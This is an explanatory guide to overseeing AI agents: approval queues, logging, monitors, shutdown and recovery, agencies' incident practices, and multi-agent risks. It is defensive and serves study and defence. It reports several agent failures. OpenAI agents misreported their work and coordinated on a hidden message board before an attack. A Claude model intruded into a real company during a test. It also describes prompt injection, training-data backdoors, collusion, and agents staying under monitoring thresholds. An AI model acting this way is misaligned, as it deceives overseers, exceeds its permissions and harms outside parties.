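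## Supervising, stopping and recovering

Limits on access don't prevent all harm. The invoice agent can still draft a false payment, and its sandbox may have a gap nobody has found. The company also needs human approval for the most serious actions, records and monitoring for the rest, and a rehearsed way to stop the agent and repair the damage.

### Where to put human approval

Waiting for approval is worthwhile when an action is irreversible, could be costly, or affects someone outside the company. An e-mail to a supplier costs nothing to send, but the supplier may act on it before anyone can correct it. The table sorts some of the accounts department's actions by these criteria.

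| Action | Can the company undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | There is nothing to undo | The agent |
| Draft a payment | Yes, by deleting the draft | The agent |
| Ask a supplier for a missing order number | No | The agent if it can send only a fixed message, otherwise a clerk |
| Release a payment | Only if the bank can recover the money | A clerk |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, but payments may already have gone astray | A clerk, after phoning the supplier |
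| Delete a financial record | Only from a backup | A clerk |

The clerk has to see the action itself, not just the agent's description of it, because a hijacked agent could describe a payment as "routine correction, already checked". The harness should therefore build the approval request from the actual amount, supplier and account, and show the original invoice alongside. It should cancel the approval if any of these details change afterwards.

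### Why approving everything fails

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions an hour, the harness sends 4% of them to a person, and each review takes five minutes. Those 12 reviews fill one reviewer's hour. Reviewing all 300 actions would take 25 hours for every hour the agent runs. If one reviewer had to check every action at the agent's pace, they would have 12 seconds for each, which is too little time to read an invoice.

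Even 4% is too much for one person in practice, because requests arrive unevenly and a reviewer with no spare time can't catch up after a busy spell. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time until a decision as 5 ÷ (1 − u) minutes, where u is the fraction of the reviewer's time spent reviewing. Sending 2% of actions for review takes up half the reviewer's time, so a decision takes 10 minutes on average. At 3.2% it takes 25 minutes, and at 4% the queue keeps growing.

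Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably reasonable, so this doesn't prove that the users were careless. But someone who nearly always says yes has little reason to expect the next request to be different.

Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking for any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. This often works for programmers because they can test code and restore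 an earlier version, but a clerk who steps in after releasing a payment may be too late.

A company can test its reviewers by adding false drafts to the queue and making sure that the bank can't pay them. If a clerk catches eight out of ten, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but with so few drafts the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

### What to record

Most actions will go ahead without approval, so the company needs a log of what happened. Each entry should contain the text the agent had just read, the exact request it made, the credential it used and the result. It should also identify the model version and anyone who approved the action. The harness and the proxy should write these entries, because an agent may misreport its own work, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the summer's incidents.

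As a further check, an ordinary program could compare the company's payment log with an outside record, such as the bank's statement, every night. A payment that appears only on the statement would mean that someone, or the agent itself, had found a way to pay that bypasses the log.

Detailed logs also create a risk. If they contain every e-mail and order the agent reads, they bring together the data that the access limits kept apart. The company should restrict who can read the logs and delete them when it no longer needs them.

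### Monitors and false alarms

A monitor checks an agent's activity as it happens and can block an action, pause the agent or alert a person. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. The simplest monitors are fixed rules, such as one that pauses the agent if it pays the same supplier twice in an hour. Others are language models that read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. They can detect problems that no rule covers, but AISI cautions that many of the techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

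Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is so much data to review. A company with one invoice agent has far less data and a more predictable task, so it can rely more on fixed rules.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every 10,000 actions, and fewer than one alert in 100 will be real. At 300 actions an hour, staff will have about three false alarms to investigate every hour. They may start to dismiss alerts, even though the monitor is working as designed.

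One remedy is to give each kind of alert its own response. A slightly unusual invoice can wait for the clerk's next review, while a payment missing from the log should pause the agent at once. Every alert that needs a person should have a named recipient and a default action for when nobody answers.

### When two checks are better than one

Suppose a monitor misses 5% of false payments and a clerk misses 20%. If either can stop a payment and their misses are independent, 1% of false payments (0.05 × 0.20) will get past both, or ten in every 1,000.

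The calculation changes if the same payments tend to fool both the monitor and the clerk. If the clerk misses half of the payments that the monitor misses, 0.05 × 0.50, or 2.5%, get through. If the clerk misses all of them, 5% get through, the same as with the monitor alone. A skilful forgery is likely to be harder than average for both to catch. The clerk may also look less carefully at a payment that the monitor has passed.

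The arrangement of the checks matters even more. To save time, a company may show the clerk only the payments that the monitor flags. The clerk then never sees the 5% of false payments that the monitor misses, and wrongly approves a fifth of the 95% that the monitor catches. The system stops 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, of false payments and lets 24% through. The same two checks can therefore let through 1% or 24% of false payments, depending on whether either one can stop a payment alone or both have to object.

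This is a reason to send the clerk every payment that would do serious harm if false, whether or not the monitor flags it. The clerk can also review a random sample of the rest. When the company tests the two checks with false drafts, it should count how many drafts get past both instead of multiplying the checks' separate miss rates.

Two AI monitors are especially likely to miss the same things if they share a model. AI developers often build monitors from their own internal models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

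### Why monitoring is getting harder

An AI system's monitorability is the extent to which monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. AISI tracked the properties that monitorability depends on in pre-release tests of frontier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they anticipated. This matters beyond AISI's tests because developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes.

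A miss rate that a company measured with last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's, and the company should not give an agent more access simply because it is monitored.

AI companies quickly tightened their containment after the summer's incidents. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the companies' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that nobody can contain or control what they can't see.

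The last part is slightly overstated, since a missing credential limits an agent even if nobody is watching. But the argument holds for control, which also requires knowing when a barrier has failed. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its agents' intrusions, and until then nobody had a reason to close the gap.

### Deciding before the alert

Some responses have to start before staff can meet to discuss them. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide to defending against attackers who use automated tools, cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of intrusions that another firm investigated, they stole data within 72 minutes. A malfunctioning agent can work just as fast as these criminals, so OpenAI's new rule, which gives staff 30 minutes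 to establish that a severe alert is false, might already be too slow.

The FBI advises organisations to decide in advance which protections run automatically, who can act without waiting, and which decisions remain with the person responsible for the service. Automatic pausing is an easy choice for an invoice agent, because a mistaken pause delays some invoices until a clerk checks the alert, while mistakenly continuing could cost as much as the daily payment cap. Shutting down an agent that keeps a hospital's records available would need more thought, because the shutdown could harm patients.

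Saul (2026), who leads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, recommends preparing a decision tree for containment that sets out what the organisation can isolate without stopping its essential work, and the consequences of doing nothing. Saul also advises listing the AI system's credentials (as the invoice company has already done), mapping where its data goes, and recording how it tends to fail, including where a compromise could look like normal behaviour.

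### The American agencies' ten practices

In October 2026, after the summer's incidents, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, develops technical standards for the US government and industry.

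The agencies write "super intelligence (SI)" where most others write AI, but the term doesn't imply that an agent outperforms people. They define an SI agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act autonomously towards a specified goal, so the invoice agent qualifies. The table lists the ten practices, with examples of how the invoice company might apply them.

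| Stage | Practices | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Restrict its access and rehearse a shutdown |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Validating and securing the monitors | Compare its log with the bank statement and test the monitor with false drafts |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Mitigating and shutting down undesired activity | Copy its working files and stop its payments |
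| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before a restart | Repeat the failure in a copy of the system |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Sharing information publicly | Tell the suppliers and any authority that needs to know |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say only that the practices may also apply to deployers, but when the NSA (2026) announced them, it strongly encouraged every organisation that uses SI to adopt them. An ordinary company can use the five stages as they are, though it will have less need for some of the details, such as the advice to watch for channels through which an agent could copy its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

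Some of the preparation is useful to any organisation. The agencies advise writing a control policy with a response to each foreseeable scenario, and automating its enforcement. They also recommend scoring the severity of incidents, holding drills, and giving outsiders a way to report that an agent has affected them. Organisations should design security controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes people make when setting up a system.

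Johnson adds that the agencies want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks, and want companies to be more open to independent auditors. Critics already complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR, instead of established security firms. The two kinds of reviewer could complement each other, because security firms know how to trace an intrusion and METR has more experience of how agents behave.

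### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for defining the agent's task or ensuring human oversight. The incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

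"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If the invoice agent follows instructions in a forged e-mail and pays a fraudster, the agencies would regard the payment as instructed, so they would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. If the agent gets around a spending limit on its own initiative to pay an invoice on time, that is a control incident. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples.

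This distinction helps investigators, because the first case calls for better protection against outsiders and the second raises doubts about the model. It is less helpful in the first few minutes, when nobody knows why the money is leaving. A company's shutdown plan should therefore cover both cases, and staff can classify the incident later.

### Shutting down the invoice agent

Suppose the company lets the agent release routine payments to known accounts, up to $60,000 a day. A monitor detects that the agent has made 30 payments of $800 to the same supplier in five minutes. The company has lost $24,000 and is losing $4,800 more every minute.

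The first step is to halt the agent. The harness must block new actions and turn off the triggers, or the next e-mail will restart the agent. It must also stop any subagents and hold queued payments. Pausing the agent is better than deleting it, because its memory may show what happened.

Next, an administrator revokes the agent's credentials, including tokens and logged-in sessions, because an attacker may have copied them or a program the agent started may still be using them. The service that issues tokens must also stop issuing new ones to the agent. Then the administrator cuts the agent's network connections, including its routes to the proxy and the model's provider, which stops any program still running from sending out data. One prepared command should carry out all three steps, because an administrator who has to find three sets of instructions could take ten minutes and lose most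 of what remains under the cap.

The company now preserves the evidence. It copies the agent's memory and files, the logs, the supplier's e-mails and the exact instructions the agent was using, and stores the copies where none of the agent's accounts can change them. It should also ask the model's provider to keep its own records. In a checklist, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks whether an organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only that it had found no sign of tampering. If the company immediately made a digital fingerprint of each file and stored it elsewhere, it could later show that its copies hadn't changed since.

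The agencies number these steps differently, with evidence collection before shutdown, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) presents them in the same order. An investigator might prefer this order if the agent is doing no immediate harm, because watching it could reveal other compromised systems. When money is leaving the account, stopping the agent has to come first. Stopping the agent and preserving evidence conflict less if the harness saves evidence continuously. Continuous saving is particularly important when an agent runs on single-use infrastructure, as the agencies recommend, because its files may disappear when it stops. OpenAI lost evidence in a similar way when it rebuilt its package store and wiped the agents' message board.

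The company then reverses what it can. A clerk phones the bank to recall the payments, and the supplier to ask for any money the bank can't recover. If the agent has changed records, an administrator restores them from a backup made before the first wrong action, which may have happened long before the first alert. People or ordinary programs should do this work, rather than the agent that caused the damage. Nobody can reverse a leak of bank details, but the company can warn the suppliers to expect fraudulent calls.

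Before restarting the agent, the company has to find the cause and verify that the containment works. It can replay the supplier's e-mails in a copy of the system with a dummy payment service, confirm that the old credentials no longer work, and look for anything the agent left behind, such as scheduled tasks or notes to itself. If the cause remains unknown, the agent can go back to drafting payments for a clerk. OpenAI's agents had a new message board a day after tests resumed, which shows the danger of restarting too soon.

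AISI's recovery from its own incident is a better example. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and made its planned changes to internet access, monitoring and test design a condition for resuming them. With help from the NCSC, it completed the first phase of this work and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, about two months after the incident. A company with an invoice agent should need less time, but it can also set its conditions for a restart before there is pressure to resume.

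The last step is to notify those affected, but the company shouldn't wait until the other steps are finished. It should tell the suppliers as soon as it knows they may be at risk, even if it can't yet explain the cause. Laws and contracts may also set deadlines. EU data protection law, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator.

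A drill can test the whole procedure before a real failure. The most useful measurement is the time from the alert to the agent's last action. At the rate in this example, cutting that time from ten minutes to one would save $43,200, unless the cap stopped the payments first.

### Whether the practices leave victims exposed

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agencies' practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One practice is to coordinate with affected parties, and another includes a way for outsiders to report harm. But the practices are voluntary, so a victim can't use them to demand a prompt warning or a copy of an agent's logs.

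An operator also can't warn victims if it doesn't know what its agent has done. Hugging Face announced the summer's attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic could tell victims only after searching its records. Better monitoring by operators would therefore help victims at least as much as better reporting rules.

The usual channels for sharing information about incidents may not reach victims either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society from formal incident reports to a government body. A developer could do both without telling the company whose server its agent entered.

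In the agencies' defence, they wrote the practices for organisations that run agents, and stopping an agent at its source protects everyone it might have reached. Victims can also find advice elsewhere. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA has issued separate guidance on defending against attacks that use AI, and the FBI's advice is for defenders too. Many defences work equally well against a criminal or a developer's test agent.

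The criticism is still largely right, because better defences don't determine what an operator owes its victims. NIST acknowledges part of this gap. Its bulletin on a May meeting with more than 400 participants, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

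Until someone settles these responsibilities, a company can protect itself partly through its contracts. One item on the SANS checklist is whether an organisation's response plan covers a breach of its systems by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its own customers. The invoice company could require its software suppliers to report such a breach within a day of discovering it and to hand over the relevant logs. But it would have no such contract with an AI developer it had never dealt with. The real company that Claude Opus 4.7 broke into during a test was probably in this position.

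## When the agent deals with agents run by others

Suppose one of the invoice company's suppliers also deploys an agent, which sends invoices and answers questions about them. The invoice company can restrict, monitor and stop its own agent, but it can't read the other agent's instructions, revoke its credentials or find out which model it runs on. If the two agents misunderstand each other about a delivery, each company has only half the record of how it happened.

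Offering separate services for people and agents won't reliably prevent such encounters. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent can use the service meant for people, and that capable agents increasingly solve the puzzles websites use to keep programs out.

### Three tiers of shared rules

In their framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

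| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Who can apply controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | It knows where each agent came from | That organisation | The reader and the investigator in the divided invoice system |
| Federated governance | Several organisations together, or a marketplace they join | The shared rules bind every member | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared framework for dealings between them | A purchasing agent that negotiates with suppliers' agents in a marketplace |
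| Open environments | Nobody, for the environment as a whole | Only what each side can verify, which may be nothing | Each organisation for its own agents, while the rest takes collective action | An agent that deals with strangers on the web |

Under federated governance, the organisations sign an agreement and their agents use shared infrastructure. The agreement might define "delivery" and name someone to settle disputes, while the infrastructure might reject any message that doesn't follow the common format. Each tier has the risks of the one before it and adds new ones.

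A company changes tier when its agent's connections change, however capable the agent is, and this can happen by accident. The security company Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent set up a new chat connection, through which an attacker's bot could send it instructions. If an agent in a supervised marketplace did this, it would be dealing with a stranger, and the marketplace's rules would no longer protect it.

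Reid and colleagues did not measure how well the controls work, and their account of open environments is partly speculative. They acknowledge, for instance, that nobody has yet observed agents taking over shared infrastructure at scale.

### Four practices under strain

The framework concentrates on attribution, oversight, evaluation and authorisation, which all become harder when some of the agents belong to someone else.

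Attribution means working out which agent caused an outcome and who is responsible for that agent. Within one company, good logs are usually enough to do this. When agents from different companies interact, each company's log covers only its own side, and the two logs may identify the same agent differently. Reid and colleagues suggest shared identities and a common log in which each participant signs the record of its own agents' actions. Signing commits a participant to one version of events, although it doesn't prove that version is true. Even a perfect log may not show who was at fault, because some harms result from many actions that were each reasonable.

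Oversight depends on people being able to follow what agents do and intervene. A company may see everything its own agents do and still miss a pattern that spans many companies.

Evaluation is harder because a company can't put other companies' agents in its test environment. It can build imitations, but the test's value then depends on how accurately the company guesses the real agents' behavior. Joint tests in a shared sandbox would be better, but they still have limits in open environments, where an agent's owner may want to hide what it can do. If an ability doesn't appear in testing, no number of tests can prove that the agent lacks it. Results also go out of date. A booking agent that passed its tests alongside a handful of other agents may compete with dozens six months later.

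Authorisation means ensuring that an agent acts only with a mandate from the person or organisation it represents. The framework uses a purchase as an example of how this can fail.

### A purchase on an outdated limit

In this hypothetical case, a company sends a purchasing agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware, with permission to spend up to $20,000. Each supplier has its own selling agent. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the person responsible realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. But the agent checked its spending limit only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above $10,000. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

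A spending cap at the bank would stop a runaway invoice agent, but it gives less protection here. The bank could refuse the payment, but the company might still owe the money, and the supplier may already have shipped the servers. Once another party has acted on a commitment, the company can't undo it the way it could restore its own database from a backup.

The buyer can fix part of the problem alone by making the agent recheck its authority just before it commits. Other remedies depend on the marketplace, which could require both agents to exchange a structured statement of the terms before a deal becomes binding, or give buyers a cooling-off period. The drawback of a cooling-off period is that sellers must hold stock for a sale that may not happen.

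### The advice that carries over

When an agent deals with outsiders, having its own identity, complete logs and limited access is at least as important. Limited access is especially valuable because it works even if the company knows nothing about the other side. The restricted invoice agent can only draft one payment to a supplier on file, so even a persuasive message from a supplier's agent can't get it to do more.

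Logs and identities also make other controls possible. Companies can combine their records of an incident only if each of them kept logs. A reputation system, which lets an agent see how others have fared with a potential trading partner, needs stable identities, because otherwise an agent with a bad record can return under a new name.

Within a company, a separate account is enough to distinguish an agent's actions from a clerk's. Outsiders also need to verify who is accountable for the agent and whether several agents have the same owner. Otherwise, one party can pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. For example, it could register four agents and use three of them to praise the fourth.

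A large number of agents may represent far fewer people. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one person for every 88. Running many agents isn't fraud in itself, but a thousand favourable reviews on such a network could come from a dozen people.

### When every agent obeys its limits

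Checking permissions one action at a time can miss harmful repetition as well as harmful combinations of tools. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of a $4,800 bank transfer. One looks normal, but five in a row to the same destination look like structuring, the offence of splitting a sum to keep each part below the amount that triggers a check.

Marín and Chaudhary propose to allow an action only if

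S ≥ U + SB + RG + ε

S is the agent's capacity to act correctly, as estimated from what the system can observe. U, SB and RG estimate risks that a single action doesn't reveal. U is the risk that the agent's behaviour has drifted, SB is the risk of systematic bias against some group of people, and RG is the gap between how an action looks alone and what it means as part of a sequence. ε is the safety margin. Five matching transfers would raise RG until the system blocked the next one. The method is plausible, but its designers have yet to evaluate it quantitatively. It also finds suspicious sequences by matching them to patterns, so it could miss an unfamiliar one.

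Their example concerns one series of transfers. A fraudster could also send the same forged $4,800 invoice to five companies that each let their agent pay up to $5,000 without approval. Each agent would make one ordinary payment within its limit, and the fraudster would collect $24,000, or $960,000 with 200 companies. A check on each agent's history would find nothing, because no company would have a suspicious sequence in its records.

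Only someone with a wider view could notice, such as the bank that holds the receiving account or a monitoring service that combines the companies' records. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) makes the same point about alignment, arguing that checking each agent separately can't assure the safety of a system in which agents delegate tasks and combine their abilities.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

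Joint failures don't need a fraudster either. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide them into three kinds:

- **Miscoordination** happens when agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it together.
- **Conflict** happens when agents have different goals and end up with a result that another outcome could have improved on for at least one of them without hurting the rest.
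- **Collusion** is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market.

To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A pair without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). These rates can't be used to estimate how often today's agents will fail, because GPT-3.5 is long out of date and the training gave the two models conflicting rules. But each trained model was following a good rule, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

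Two companies can also mean different things by the same word. A supplier's agent may fill in a "deadline" field with the day the goods leave the warehouse, while the buyer's agent reads it as the day they arrive. A form with fixed fields prevents many misunderstandings inside one company, but companies that deal with each other also have to agree on what the fields mean.

Agents can come into conflict by doing what suits their own users. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town, let its user choose later and cancel the rest. In GovSim, researchers tested how 15 language models shared a resource in simulations of fishing, grazing and pollution. Hammond and colleagues report that even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. If one company tells its agents to take less, it may just leave more for other agents to take,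 so the limits have to apply to all participants.

The best real-world evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, according to Hammond and colleagues, while Reid and colleagues give about 36% for markets with two or three. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate and weren't built on language models. An algorithm can learn from prices alone that undercutting a rival brings a quick response and lower profits for both. Companies benefit when their agents collude and have little reason to look for it, so the marketplace or a regulator has to watch for prices that move together.

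Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its owner's interests at other people's expense.

### Two opposite designs for open dealings

Some advice for single agents makes it harder for an agent to work with agents run by others. A fixed list of approved services keeps the agent away from malicious ones, but it also stops the agent from trying a new supplier. Restricting messages to fixed forms makes it harder to hide an instruction in them, but also harder to make an unusual offer. Withholding private information protects the company, yet two agents can't arrange a delivery if neither may say when anyone is available. An agent that must wait for human approval can miss a seller's offer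 that expires in seconds.

Reid and colleagues describe two ways to resolve this for open environments, and they lead to opposite kinds of agent.

The company can restrict the agent to a narrow goal, a written procedure, a few tools and an approved source of facts, and treat everyone the agent deals with as potentially hostile. Buddy, which helps customers of the Australian hardware chain Bunnings choose products, is one such agent. A customer's own agent can do little harm by talking to Buddy, because Buddy can't do much. This design suits simple, high-volume tasks, but it gives up most of what makes a general-purpose agent attractive.

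Alternatively, the company can keep a flexible agent with wide powers and give it ways to establish trust. The agent voluntarily adopts shared standards, finds other agents that do the same, and checks their claims through common services such as identity registries. For example, a buyer's agent might prove that it has enough money without revealing its balance. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, because many independent authorities operate in the same environment and none controls all of it.

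Most of the necessary services are immature, although payment services are more developed. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant and the banks involved can see that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made the purchase. Agent Pay shows who authorised a payment, but not whether the agent understood the offer or chose an honest seller.

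For now, the locked-down design is the better choice for any agent that can commit a company's money. A flexible agent depends on registries and reputation scores that might be false, and the company can't repair them. Locking down the invoice agent sacrifices little, since most of its work is routine and a clerk can handle the exceptions. A company that depends on finding new trading partners gives up more, but it could let a flexible agent search and negotiate, and have a person sign the contract.

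### General ability spread across many agents

A larger worry is that many limited agents could together acquire abilities that none has alone. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in such a group of agents. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and call the distributed version "patchwork AGI". All five authors work at Google DeepMind.

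They argue that an orchestrator can combine agents with different strengths to produce work, such as a financial report, that none could do alone. Using the most capable model for simple jobs is expensive, so companies will keep buying cheaper specialists and dividing work among them. Common protocols let agents find one another and exchange work. As these connections multiply, the network could become able to do almost anything. This could happen gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator.

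No single developer would be responsible for testing such a system, and there might be no clear moment when it arrived. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to govern the dealings between agents as well as the agents themselves. They propose a controlled market with four layers of protection.

The design of the market comes first. Agents would trade inside a sandbox with monitored connections to the outside world, and each would have an identity tied to a legal owner. An agent would pay a deposit before taking on a risky task and forfeit it for malicious or negligent behavior. It would also pay for the trouble it caused others. For instance, an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant with its existing contents would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. Automatic circuit breakers could slow a few agents or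 pause almost the whole market.

In the next layer, individual agents would have to meet safety standards before entering the market. Each would need an off-switch that also stopped any work it had passed to other agents. The third layer is monitoring, with human overseers who can intervene. Software would map which agents work together and look for stable groups that might be turning into an "intelligence core". The last layer is outside the market and includes liability law, insurance and limits on how much computing power one group of agents can gather.

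The monitoring proposal from Tomašev and colleagues is relevant to the $4,800 transfers. They expect advanced agents to learn where fixed thresholds are and stay just below them, so they want triggers that change and that participants can't see. Such triggers make sense for deciding when to investigate, but they would be a poor way to set permissions, because a company can't configure its agent to obey an undisclosed limit.

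### Objections to the patchwork argument

Single agents have improved a great deal since Tomašev and colleagues published *Distributional AGI Safety*. The paper cited time horizons of under three hours for most models on software tasks, while METR's November figure for the best models is about a working week. The more one agent can do, the less it needs partners. In experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, teams also did no better on average than single agents. Cost is still a reason to use other agents, because a cheap specialist can be worth using even when a better generalist exists.

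*AGIs as collectives* instead describes a group of similar agents that are each generally intelligent and can swap roles. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board resemble such a group more than a patchwork of specialists. Their case also shows that monitoring for group behaviour isn't enough by itself, because OpenAI staff noticed the messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

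A network of agents may also fail to act as one. In *The gathering swarm*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Gharbawi says critics doubt that decentralised agents could keep coherent objectives, since parts of the network might develop conflicting goals. Gharbawi replies that human societies manage similar problems with norms and institutions. That reply makes distributed intelligence more credible, but people took a long time to build those institutions.

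Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposed market. It has economic value only if agents can affect the outside world, but every connection that lets them do so is also a possible escape route. They think human checks on important decisions are probably necessary, yet a capable system could overwhelm reviewers with requests or manipulate them. Safety checks also take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. To prevent this, the market would include safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. But buyers may not pay extra when the harm would fall on someone else.

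They also worry that a powerful company, or the agents themselves, could capture the institutions that run the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent economies by whether people planned them and by how freely they connect to the human economy. It treats the unplanned and freely connected kind as the default. Someone would have to persuade companies whose agents already trade on the open web to accept the new fees and restrictions of a controlled market, so such a market probably needs the backing of governments or large platforms.

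The proposal is useful even if patchwork AGI never appears, because verified owners, deposits and circuit breakers would also help against fraud, collusion and ordinary mistakes. Like Hyland and colleagues, Tomašev and colleagues expect dealings between agents to be easier to observe than the inner workings of one very capable model. But Reid and colleagues warn that agents may drift towards a shorthand that people can't follow, because it is more efficient.

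### Whether an ecosystem spreads risk or gathers it again

Gharbawi argues that distributed systems have no single point of failure, because other parts can compensate when one breaks. This is true of many everyday failures. If one supplier's agent stops working, other suppliers can still send invoices, and a mistake in one company's settings doesn't affect other companies.

But separate companies often depend on the same few things. If 1,000 companies each run an agent and 600 of those agents use the same model, a single attack on the model could affect all 600, even though the companies have different owners and passwords. This kind of common-cause failure also limits the benefit of dividing work inside one company, and using different models only partly prevents it.

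Tools are another shared dependency. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which many agents use a popular server that supplies market data. An attacker compromises the server and hides instructions in otherwise correct answers. Within hours, agents at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another are following those instructions. Reid and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers poisoned a small part of a model's training data to plant a hidden weakness. The weakness survived later training and caused leaks of confidential information more than 80% of the time. Every company that built an agent on that model would have inherited it.

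The tools themselves may be becoming more alike. Reid and colleagues cite AISI research on servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If a few coding models write most of these tools, a mistake that one model tends to make could appear in many of them.

Agents can also cause trouble together when each one is working correctly. If thousands of shopping agents all switch to the cheapest insurer on the same morning, the insurer may raise its price, and the agents will then all switch to the next one. Algorithmic trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly cut the value of American shares by about $1 trillion. A short compulsory delay before each transaction would slow such a cycle, but it would also slow honest customers.

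Shared safeguards concentrate risk too. If every company trusts one identity registry, an attacker who controls it can impersonate any supplier. Several competing registries would avoid this, but some might have no record of an agent that another had verified. The layers of a controlled market would have a similar weakness if the traders, monitors and AI judges all ran on the same model.

An ecosystem therefore spreads the risk of local failures but concentrates other risks in its shared models, tools and registries. The invoice company can't change how many others use its model, but its own access limits still determine how much it loses when that model fails, regardless of anyone else's limits.

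### Who could close the gaps

Reid and colleagues do not recommend new laws, but they identify problems that no deploying company can solve alone. The table shows who could act on the main ones and what was available when they wrote in August 2026.

| Gap | Who could act | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying who is behind an agent | A standards body, with government funding | Mature technical standards, but no widely trusted body to issue identities |
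| Judging an agent's reputation | Several platforms together | No working system that both resists fake identities and encourages negative reports |
| Learning from other companies' failures | Deployers and developers, by agreement or under a legal duty | Public databases, mostly of incidents that were already public |
| Testing agents from different companies together | Members of a marketplace, with researchers | Early test environments |
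| Monitoring a whole population of agents | The operator of a marketplace, but nobody on the open web | Research methods at an early stage |
| Halting a failure that spreads across platforms | Platforms and registries together, probably with legal protection | Models to copy from stock markets and cybersecurity, but no agreed procedure |

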